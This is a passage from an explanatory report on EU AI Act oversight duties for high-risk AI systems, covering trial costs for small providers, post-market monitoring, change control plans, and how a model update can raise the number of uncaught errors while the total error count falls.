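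These illustrative sums are small compared with the cost of developing most high-risk systems, but they could seriously burden a small provider that had to repeat the trial for every customer and update. To reduce this burden, the provider could run one full trial of the product, and each deployer could then run a shorter check with its own staff and workload. Several small providers could also share a set of test cases, as long as they replaced the cases before reviewers learned to recognise them.

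According to the Council of the EU, the July 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized providers use a simpler quality management system, which was previously open only to the very smallest. The amendments also give these providers priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test systems under official supervision. More kinds of product can now be tested in real-world conditions, with safeguards. The duties in Article 14 still apply, and a sandbox would be a good place to run a trial with overseers.

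A small provider can also reduce the need for a trial by relying less on reviewers in its safety case. For example, if the software stops whenever a CV loses text, the provider doesn't need to prove that reviewers would catch that error. A wrongful rejection harms an applicant just as much when the provider is small, so cost is a better reason for accepting cheaper evidence than for accepting none.

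### When the system changes and expectations do not

An audit before release describes one version of a system. Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which changed underlying models and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year. They argue that an audit standard written for the original version would soon have been inadequate. A hospital or employer may not notice such a change if it happens inside a model that the system's provider rents from another company.

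The AI Act requires providers to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that this should let providers learn from experience and correct problems in time, including in systems that continue to learn after release. According to the online guide *Article 72*, the Commission is due to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The rules for Annex III systems apply only three months after that date.

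Performance data alone can miss the effect of an update on overseers. Suppose a hiring program makes 100 errors a month, 80 of them on two-column CVs. Recruiters know about these and catch 90%, but they catch only 30% of the others. An update then reduces the errors on two-column CVs to ten but introduces new ones on foreign qualifications:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
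| Errors on two-column CVs | 80 | 10 |
| Other errors | 20 | 50 |
| All errors | 100 | 60 |
| Uncaught errors | 22 | 36 |

The provider would correctly report 40% fewer errors, even though the number of errors that harm applicants rose by almost two-thirds. The recruiters are still looking for the old problem. Under a monitoring plan that recorded only the program's accuracy, this update would count as a success.

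Both European and American rules allow for planned changes. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe any changes that the provider had determined at the first conformity assessment. A substantial modification outside those plans requires a new assessment. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, a similar arrangement for AI-enabled devices. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will test them and what effects they could have. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

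These plans save time, but an auditor should check that they cover people as well as software. One of the questions from Punzi and colleagues is how a provider reassesses oversight when the model, the data or the screen changes. A useful answer would include:

- the changes that require a new test with overseers, such as a different model, a new group of patients or a redesigned warning
- a comparison of the kinds of error before and after the update, and not only of their total number
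- a short test of whether overseers can predict where the new version fails
- a small seeded-error trial that includes the new kinds of error, with a catch rate below which the organisation restores the old version or restricts the new one

Deployers have to supply some of this evidence, because the provider of a hiring program usually can't see which applicants a recruiter restored or why. The contract between them should therefore require the deployer to report overrides and missed errors, and the provider to announce updates in advance. Without the announcement, a recruiter may keep checking two-column CVs for months after an update has enabled the program to read them.
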